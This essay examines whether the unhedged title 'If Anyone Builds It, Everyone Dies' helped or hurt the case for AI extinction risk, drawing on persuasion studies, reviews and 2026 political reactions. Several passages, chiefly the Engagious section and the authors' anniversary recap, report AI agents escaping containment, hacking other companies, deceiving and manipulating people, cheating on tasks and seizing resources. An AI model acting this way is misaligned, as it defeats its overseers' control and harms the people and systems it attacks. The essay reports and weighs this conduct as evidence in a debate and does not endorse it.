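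The existential headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. The headlines had no consistent effect on worries about immediate harms. In the second study, people who had read them rated the impact of those harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. That result was borderline after the researchers corrected for the number of tests, and it did not recur in the third study. Participants worried more about immediate harms than about extinction, whatever they had read.

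That is fairly good evidence against the charge that talk of extinction distracts people from present problems. It doesn't show whether a confident warning crowds out a careful one, which was the complaint Arnold had to answer. The participants responded immediately after reading, so nobody knows how long the effect on their beliefs lasted.

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, think extinction is a poor subject for a public campaign. In October 2025 they surveyed 1,063 Americans on 18 messages about AI, three for each of six themes. Each person answered 15 questions, each of which asked them to pick the most and least compelling of four randomly selected messages. Messages about jobs did best overall, followed by those about children, and messages about existential risk did worst.

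Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that the book's title may attract attention and then make people defensive, because reminders of death lead people to cling to what they already believe. They didn't test the title, and they concede that they have no direct experimental evidence that this happens with AI. Their method also ranks messages against each other, and a warning that comes last could still persuade someone who sees no alternative. Because the study compared messages on different subjects, it doesn't show whether an author who has already decided to write about extinction should write "will" or "might". Several of the researchers work for organisations that campaign on AI or advise on policy, which is a reason for some caution, though the result doesn't obviously suit people worried about catastrophe.

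More recent focus groups suggest that people need evidence more than they need a confident speaker. In July and August 2026, the research firm Engagious played messages about AI risk to groups of conservative and liberal men and women, who turned a dial up or down as they listened to show their reactions. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that the first script relied on warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't.

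For the second round, the researchers replaced those warnings with an account of the Hugging Face incident, in which an OpenAI model had escaped its closed environment, hacked others and acted deceptively. Most participants hadn't heard of it, and many were horrified. The danger had sounded like scaremongering in the first round, but now it seemed real. The groups were small, and the second script differed in other ways too, such as including an open admission that the danger sounded like science fiction. But the change in reactions was large enough to suggest that a real event can persuade people when the authority of famous people can't. The first-round groups also supported six proposed safety policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe, so the campaigners may not have needed to convince them of the danger.

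A short explanation may also be enough to worry people. Wilson describes a pilot study on the Effective Altruism Forum in which people read a three-minute article about superintelligence. Afterwards, 52 percent said they had become moderately or much more concerned about catastrophic risks from AI, and 56 percent said they had become moderately or much more supportive of federal regulation. But asking people whether an article has changed their minds is a poor way to find out, since some will say yes to be agreeable.

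Soares helped run the study closest to the book. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed the audience at a Harvard book talk in March 2026. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, and the audience asked questions at the end. Respondents judged how likely AI was to cause human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment if companies proceeded largely unimpeded.

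Of about 180 people in the room, 89 answered both before and after. Their average estimate rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent. Most didn't change their answer, while 29 raised it and six lowered it. Among the 15 who had known only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate, nobody lowered it, and the average rise was 12 points. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimate, and two lowered it.

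In terms of Bayes' rule, the average shift for the whole audience is what a person would make on seeing evidence

(0.569 ÷ 0.431) ÷ (0.505 ÷ 0.495) ≈ 1.3

times likelier if the danger is real than if it isn't. That is a long way from the factor of 171 that would take someone from 10 to 95 percent. Harms needn't worry that an evening like this turns everyone into Yudkowsky. But people who had known only a little also gained the most confidence in their answers, 0.80 points on a five-point scale against 0.30 for the whole audience, and they are the ones with the least background for judging what they had heard.

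The study has obvious weaknesses, most of which Kestin and Soares acknowledge. The audience had chosen to attend and already thought the risk was high. People may have felt some pressure to agree with the speaker, and there was no comparison group. The study is also a poor test of bluntness, because Kestin spent much of the evening bringing up the other side. If anything, it shows that a strong warning can remain convincing to a friendly audience that also hears counterarguments.

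None of these studies compares a certain warning about AI with a hedged one.

### Do these results apply to the book?

The finding that probably applies best here is that people can trust a confident adviser even when the advice is uncertain. Gaertig and Simmons found this with sports predictions, and the experiments on news statistics fit reasonably well, since giving a precise range reduced trust only a little, less than vaguely admitting uncertainty did. On this evidence, Yudkowsky and Soares would probably not have lost much trust by writing "we are confident in our argument, and we put the chance of extinction at 95 percent." It is harder to say whether that would have persuaded more people.

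The claim about superintelligence is unfamiliar, though, and people may respond more strongly to the wording of such claims. In the 63-country study, average belief in climate change was already 85.7 percent, and even the best message raised it by only 2.3 points. Someone with no opinion about superintelligence has more room to be swayed, as the Harvard newcomers did. Wording could therefore help or hurt the book more than it would a leaflet about carbon taxes.

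Experts also disagree about superintelligence in a way they don't about unemployment. A statistician's range describes how precise one estimate is, but p(doom) figures run from below 1 percent to above 99 because people disagree. Benjamin and Budescu (2018), in *The Role of Type and Source of Uncertainty*, separated these situations by showing people sea-level projections from experts who were precise but disagreed, or who agreed but were imprecise. The research on ranges mostly concerns imprecision, so it provides little evidence about the caveat most wanted by critics who are worried about AI, which is an admission that other well-informed people think the book is wrong.

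How readers respond to an admission of doubt also depends on who makes it. The BBC's readers gave government statisticians an average of 5.28 out of seven for trustworthiness. Yudkowsky and Soares are campaigners with a book to sell. Readers who suspect them of exaggerating might trust them more for admitting doubt, while readers who suspect they are cranks might take the admission as proof that they don't know what they're talking about.

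The results on alarm apply least well to the book. Climate campaigners usually ask for carbon taxes, less meat or a few minutes of work, and health campaigners ask people to get a vaccine. Yudkowsky and Soares ask for an international treaty, and nobody has measured whether fear of AI makes people more willing to work for a treaty.

### Testing the title

An experiment on the book's wording would be cheap by the standards of this research. Everyone in it would first read the same short, neutral explanation of superintelligence. The researchers would then randomly assign people to one of five groups, four of which would read a version of the claim:

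- "If anyone builds it, everyone dies."
- "If anyone builds it with anything like today's methods and understanding, everyone dies."
- "If anyone builds it, there is a 95 percent chance that everyone dies."
- "If anyone builds it, everyone probably dies."

The fifth group would read an unrelated sentence. The last version of the claim would show whether the penalty for "probably" also applies outside sport. Yudkowsky and Soares should choose the percentage themselves, since the experiment would test what they could honestly have written.

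Participants would then say what they think the authors are claiming, including whether the claim would still hold if scientists came to understand AI much better. Their answers would be the most direct test of whether the short title misleads people. They would also estimate the risk themselves and say how far they trust the authors and whether they support a worldwide halt and several milder measures. Finally, they could do something that takes effort, such as writing a short message to their representative. The researchers would ask the main questions again a month later.

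To detect a difference of five percentage points in a yes-or-no answer, such as whether someone supports a halt, each group would need about

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.25 ÷ 0.05² ≈ 1,570

people. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5 percent, the 0.84 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference of that size, and 0.25 is the variance of an answer on which people are evenly split. Five groups would need about 7,800 people, fewer than Hoes and Gilardi recruited, plus some extra to replace those who drop out during the month.

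A second stage could borrow from the witness experiments. The researchers would tell half of each group about a prediction that Yudkowsky got wrong, then ask everyone again how much they trust the authors. If trust fell much more among people who had read the bare title than among people who had read the percentage, that would support the complaint that overconfidence damages credibility. With the same number of participants, the experiment could detect a difference of about ten points between the two drops in trust.

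The results would favor Soares's view if the bare title moved more people to act without reducing their trust in the authors, even after they learned that the prediction had failed. They would favor Nanda's view if the percentage produced as much concern and support as the title and left the authors more credible. It's also possible that the only detectable difference between the versions would be in what people think the authors mean, in which case the authors could add the condition or the number without losing anything.

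Several hours of reading a book's argument might also outweigh any effect of its title's wording. A further experiment should therefore give people the whole book in two versions, one as published and one with the half-page disclaimer that a commenter on Harms's essay drafted for the introduction. The experiment would need the publisher's permission and participants willing to read a whole book, but it would test the caveat that critics proposed on the book's intended readers.

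## What the book's bluntness did to the public debate

The book's effect on public debate is hard to measure because nobody ran a controlled experiment when it came out. In the following year, AI agents escaped from OpenAI's control, a researcher's resignation alarmed Congress, and American lawmakers proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence. The timing alone doesn't show that the book caused any of these events.

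### The first months

The book reached the *New York Times* bestseller lists, ranking seventh in combined print and e-book nonfiction and eighth in hardcover nonfiction, according to the forum post *IABIED is on the NYT bestseller list*. These rankings don't show how many copies people bought. One commenter was puzzled that a bestseller had so few Amazon reviews. Another thought that bookshops give the list some weight when deciding what to stock. If so, a good first week can lead to more sales.

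The title didn't keep the book out of respectable publications. When it was released, Semafor and *The Times* covered it, and *The Atlantic* ran an edited excerpt. Soares had also appeared on the podcast of Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump. MIRI (2025) later reported that Audible and *The New Yorker* had put the book on their lists of the year's best. As far as press attention goes, Duleba's advisers were wrong to warn her that MIRI might lose credibility by seeming weird.

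People who rarely agree also praised the book. On its first anniversary, Yudkowsky and Soares named Bannon, the television host Whoopi Goldberg and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio among its admirers. A commenter on *New endorsements for If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* thought strong endorsements were unusually helpful for a book with this title, because someone browsing can't easily tell how seriously to take it. The commenter's first thought of a bad bestseller was *The Population Bomb*, a 1968 book that predicted mass famine, and the commenter found no endorsements for it in a quick search.

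The endorsements have had some use beyond selling books. *Today might be my last birthday* lists them among several things that make it easier to get people's attention, along with Geoffrey Hinton's Nobel Prize and a statement about extinction risk that hundreds of scientists signed. The campaigner who wrote the post used to think governments could not be sane enough to intervene, but now believes that some officials will listen to scientists. These are one person's impressions, but they fit what Soares's friend said about the endorsements and Washington.

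Donors responded less strongly. At the end of 2025, MIRI held its first fundraiser in six years, with a $6 million target that it called ambitious. MIRI reports that it raised just over $1.8 million and secured all the matching funds on offer. The bestseller evidently didn't bring in as much money as MIRI had hoped, though people can agree with a book and still prefer to fund somebody else.

In January 2026, Representative Brad Sherman held up a copy of the book in Congress. This is the clearest sign of its political reach, though he may have done so because it supported what he already thought. In April, Newsday reported that Representative Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican and former Navy SEAL, had asked a panel of witnesses whether the AI race meant "simultaneously engineering our own destruction". His question shows that the worry had reached a conservative with a military background,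 but he may not have got it from the book, because people had been warning Congress about AI for years.

Outside Congress, the subject had if anything become less prominent. A 2026 podcast interview with Soares is titled *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* Its introduction recalls the open letter in which more than 30,000 people demanded a pause in AI development, and says that the public, with the exception of Soares, then moved on to using AI for work, school and children's birthday parties. An interviewer would probably not have chosen that title for a conversation with one of the book's authors if the book had transformed the debate by itself.

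### What woke people up in 2026

KLCC's *In 'The AGI Chronicles,' Kevin Roose details the feuds* (2026), a public radio item about Roose's new book, dates the change much later. In October 2026, it described the world as waking up "in the past month or so" to warnings that AI could escape and kill everyone. By then, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* had been on sale for more than a year.

Most people point to the resignation of Jacob Coxon on 8 September 2026. Coxon, 27, had trained new models at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. Philbrick (2026), in Slate's newsletter, quotes him complaining that neither company was behaving responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives". Within three days, Solender (2026), in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*, described the reaction to warnings from Anthropic insiders. One House Democrat wanted Congress to act "with urgency".

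On 23 September, lawmakers including Bernie Sanders proposed something very close to what Yudkowsky and Soares had asked for. *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026) reports that the bill would ban superintelligence permanently and create a cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence. Like the book's cover, the bill leaves out the condition in the thesis sentence. A permanent ban goes further than that sentence supports, and further than the treaty drafted by MIRI's own governance team, whose restrictions could eventually end.

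The book may have helped make such a proposal thinkable, but the bill appeared a year after the book and two weeks after Coxon resigned. *So where's this AI thing going*, an attempt to explain the danger to the public, credits the shift in acceptable opinion to Coxon and to *An Alien Mind*, a statement by OpenAI's chief scientist. Duncan (2026), who is hostile to the whole movement in *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse*, also tells readers who have only recently begun to worry about AI that the reason is probably a resignation letter.

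Coxon's warning differed from the book in too many ways to show that hedging made it work better. His message did leave the outcome open, since a gambler can win, and headlines reported him as warning that AI *could* kill everyone. But he had also just left a job at one of the companies he was accusing, could describe how they behaved from the inside, and was speaking after a summer of alarming incidents. Congress might have reacted the same way if he had written "everyone will die". His message was also blunt about the companies' conduct, as Soares had been asking people to be.

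Hedged warnings drew complaints too. Forlini (2026) objected in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030* that Coxon didn't tell people what to do about the danger, which the book at least does. Linford (2026) reports in *Inside the labs, the doom consensus cracks* that staff at OpenAI, Meta and DeepMind found the extinction warnings vague. In *Republican Lawmakers Question Big Tech's AI Doomsday Warnings*, Prior (2026) describes growing suspicion in Congress about why industry leaders were issuing warnings. Adding "could" or "probably" to a warning doesn't address any of these complaints.

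Opinion polls can't easily separate the book's effect from other influences. Pollsters would need to have asked the same question before the book came out in September 2025 and again before the AI incidents began in May 2026. A rise between the summer of 2025 and the autumn of 2026 could also reflect the incidents, Coxon's resignation and another year of people using AI at work. Even a poll taken before the incidents would have to ask whether people had heard of the book, and those who had would differ in other ways from those who hadn't.

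*The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones* shows how the causes can work together. Its author was frightened in 2022 by Yudkowsky's list of reasons to expect doom, but found it convincing without it seeming quite real, and did little about it. Later the author came to prefer more moderate writers and was "distinctly underwhelmed" by the book. The behaviour of AI agents in 2026 finally made the risk feel real. That fits Engagious's focus groups, where an account of the Hugging Face incident impressed people who had shrugged off warnings from famous men. But the author already knew the argument when the incidents happened, and may have understood them better as a result. If the book prepared many other readers in the same way, it could have mattered a good deal even if it didn't persuade them when they read it.

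### The authors' review after a year

Yudkowsky and Soares, with Duncan Sabien, published their own assessment on 16 September 2026, the first anniversary of the book's release. Its title, *One Year Closer*, is as unhedged as the book's. They gave away 1,000 electronic copies to mark the day.

Most of the events in Yudkowsky and Soares's recap are about AI getting more capable or out of hand. By March, Anthropic had found that its Mythos model could hack at the level of a nation state. In May, agents began breaking loose inside OpenAI and soon reached the internet. By July they were hacking other companies, and in a similar incident at Anthropic, agents were manipulating people. OpenAI gave a partial account at the end of July, but Yudkowsky and Soares say the truth, which came out in August, was much worse. Groups of agents had cooperated to cheat on their tasks and acquire resources. They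 had also investigated their own mortality, argued with and pressured one another, and chosen leaders.

These events are better evidence for parts of the book than anything the authors had when they wrote it. Barnett and colleagues had complained that the chapter on AI systems acquiring the wrong goals contained stories instead of research results. By autumn 2026, real agents had sought resources and internet access when nobody wanted them to.

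The incidents also fit the critics' views in some respects. Agents that debate, put pressure on their peers and appoint leaders seem rather human, and Barnett and colleagues had argued that AI misbehaviour looks human rather than alien. The agents also failed to take over the world. By the authors' own account, several of these agent "civilizations" arose and were wiped out over the summer, so developers had more than one failure to learn from, roughly as Collier expected. Yudkowsky and Soares can reply that these agents were too weak to win and that the danger comes from later ones that are strong enough. That position is consistent, but it means the incidents support the book's claims about what AI systems will want much more than its claim that the final attempt must fail. The incidents give no reason to remove the condition from the thesis sentence, and whether that sentence should include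 "probably" is as debatable as before.

### Readers who came to it from outside

Jeremy Williams, who writes about the environment on his blog The Earthbound Report, says in a *Book Review* of November 2026 that he ruled the book out at once because its title was so hyperbolic. He was sent a free copy and left it unread, but people he respected kept mentioning the book, so he eventually read it.

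Williams enjoyed the book and learned something from it about how machine learning works. He doubted that a superintelligence would want to consume everything, which he thought sounded more like American capitalism, and he disliked the authors' "cocksure confidence". He quoted their boast that they have not taken refuge in words like "maybe" and "possibly". The boast shows that Yudkowsky and Soares left such words out on purpose and consider them evasive. Williams took this as contempt for nuance. He thinks there are many good reasons to slow AI down, but that books like this one polarise people and make a difficult political conversation harder.

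Other readers from outside the field liked the tone better. *If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies, a semi-outsider review* reports that the book moved its reviewer towards worrying about extinction but "definitely" didn't convince them. Yudkowsky and Soares seemed entirely sincere to the reviewer, who found them much more convincing because their proposal threatens technology companies' profits. Industry leaders can't easily earn trust that way, as the suspicion in Congress shows. *If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies, another semi-outsider review* says the title only partly summarizes the thesis, then states the thesis in full. That reviewer had wanted a simple, clear argument for a near-newcomer and mostly got one.

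The most dramatic change of mind was that of cipher, a blogger who had read only to page 49 before publishing a critical first instalment. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies review part 2*, cipher still calls the early arguments simplistic and complains about the book's account of an OpenAI model that hacked a computer system, pointing out that somebody had prompted it to hack one. But cipher says in the subtitle that the authors were persuasive enough to change the blogger's mind. They did so with the arguments in the later chapters, after the title and the opening had failed to persuade.

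Four reviewers don't represent the reading public, and they don't include the people Nanda was worried about, who hated the title and never opened the book. The same title can put off some readers and seem honest to others. Still, none of these four responded to the certainty alone. Williams resented it, the first semi-outsider looked past it to the authors' motives, and cipher needed more pages.

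### Whether an extreme voice helps moderate ones

Some people hope that an extreme group will make moderate groups look reasonable. Researchers call this a positive radical flank effect. Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg tested the idea in two online experiments with 2,772 participants, reported in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (2022). Participants read about a moderate faction in the animal rights or climate movement and about another faction in the same movement. The researchers varied the description of the other faction and kept the description of the moderates the same.

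Participants supported the moderates more when the other faction used radical tactics, such as violence or destroying property. The moderates looked less radical by comparison, so people identified with them more easily. A radical agenda alone did not have this effect.

That makes the study hard to use in the book's defense. The experiments found a benefit from extreme tactics but none from extreme demands. Yudkowsky and Soares make an extreme demand, a worldwide halt to the development of superintelligence, but they pursue it by writing books and talking to officials. The study also didn't test the effect of being far surer of disaster than one's allies are. Someone who reads "everyone dies" may find Nanda's 20 percent more sensible by comparison, but nobody seems to have tested this.

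The reader who felt the risk in 2026 turned from Yudkowsky to more moderate voices, who were talking mainly about job losses, mass surveillance and a destabilised economy. If the extreme version of the extinction claim sends people to milder writers on a different subject, worried critics such as Shlegeris gain nothing from the contrast.

Overconfidence could also hurt those critics. Barnett and colleagues observe that AI safety has no standard argument or unifying text, though it has a central figure in Yudkowsky, and then treat his book as the nearest thing to a canonical case for doom. A reader who accepts their criticisms could easily conclude that the case for worrying about extinction has collapsed, even though Greenblatt and Nanda make different, weaker claims that most of those criticisms don't address. Critics have to choose some text to answer, and a bestseller with a memorable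 title is the obvious choice. The harm people feared is at least visible here, though nobody knows how large it is.

Duncan's essay shows that one group can also damage others through its reputation. He links warnings about AI to a history of abusive experiments, race science and fondness for autocracy in the community around Yudkowsky, and asks why the public should trust its alumni. His attack would work just as well if the book had said "probably". Researchers who share the worry about AI but don't want to be associated with that community therefore have reason to mind Yudkowsky's prominence, regardless of the book's title. Greenblatt had given a similar reason for hesitating to promote the book.

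### Yudkowsky's earlier predictions

A reader who can't judge the arguments may reasonably ask how the authors' past forecasts turned out. The Guardian's *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review* (2025) points out that Yudkowsky once expected nanotechnology to destroy humanity "no later than 2010". The reviewer lists this with other predicted disasters that didn't happen, such as Malthus's population catastrophe and the Y2K computer bug, but notes that someone who repeatedly predicts doom can be overconfident and still be right.

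Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, had collected a longer list three years earlier, in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*. Besides the nanotechnology forecast, it includes Yudkowsky's expectation in 2001 that his own small team might build a transformative AI by about 2010, and his confidence that a single project needing little computing power would advance AI in a sudden leap. In these mistaken forecasts, Yudkowsky tended to expect drastic change sooner, or more abruptly, than it came.

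The list is limited as evidence because it includes only failures, and Yudkowsky was only about twenty when he made the earliest of these forecasts. His successes include giving AI better odds than Christiano did of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025, which two systems reached that July. One forum user cited this result to defend Yudkowsky's old claim that AI would pass quickly from the level of a village idiot to Einstein's. The user argued that the best language models could barely reason at the end of 2024, so eight months later it was too soon to call the claim a mistake. *On AI Doom*, by a newcomer who spent a couple of weeks reading the pessimists, describes them as "disconcertingly right so far" and their discussions as more nuanced than expected.

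Collier complains more generally that the authors' biggest weakness is a persistent failure to update their beliefs. This is too harsh on Yudkowsky's career as a whole. He founded MIRI's predecessor in 2000 to build a superintelligence, and later decided that building one would be a catastrophe. Few people in the field have reversed themselves so completely. The criticism is fairer for the years since, because his conclusion has stayed about the same while the technology has changed a great deal.

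Garfinkel cared more about how much other people defer to Yudkowsky than about embarrassing him. He wrote the post after Yudkowsky announced in 2022 that MIRI would now aim for "death with dignity." Garfinkel observed that the announcement contained few substantial arguments but had an effect that the same words from someone else would not have had. He concluded that people were responding to Yudkowsky's reputation. This objection applies less to the book, which does contain arguments, but lay readers can't check most of them, so the authors' record is relevant. One sentence about the failed forecasts would have been a useful caveat. It might also have helped the authors, because a reader who learns about the 2010 forecast from a hostile reviewer will wonder why they didn't mention it.

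### Despair and violence

Garfinkel also thought the view that everyone is virtually certain to die soon would be "very damaging" if his community widely adopted it. The obvious danger is that people give up. The 2022 announcement invited that reaction, and people have associated Yudkowsky with the announcement ever since. Kraus opens his review of the book with it, quoting Yudkowsky's statement that humanity wouldn't solve alignment "or even try very hard".

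The book and its authors now take a different line. Their anniversary post celebrates "still being alive and fighting" and asks everyone to help. *Today might be my last birthday* sounds as frightened as anything written in this dispute, and its writer responded by taking governments more seriously than before. But people who have given up rarely publish posts about what governments should do, so the visible cases will always look energetic. MacAskill's worry that readers will despair of a decades-long ban is neither confirmed nor refuted.

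A worse possibility is that someone who thinks AI developers are about to kill everyone will attack them. *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, an essay Yudkowsky published in 2026, rules out that course in its title. The book's thesis sentence also gives a reason against it, because it applies to "any company or group, anywhere on the planet". Burning down one laboratory would leave all the others running and would probably make governments less willing to listen to anyone who shared the worry, whereas a treaty could bind every developer at once. When Yudkowsky supported air strikes on illegal data centres, he was describing how states might enforce a law, as they do with other weapons, though critics sometimes treat his support as permission for private violence.

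A frightened reader may not follow this reasoning, but a more hedged title probably wouldn't make much difference to him. Even a 20 percent chance of extinction means an expected loss of 1.6 billion of the eight billion people alive, which is enough for someone already looking for a justification for violence. An author who thinks the risk is 20 percent has the same reason as Yudkowsky to say plainly that violence is wrong and wouldn't work.
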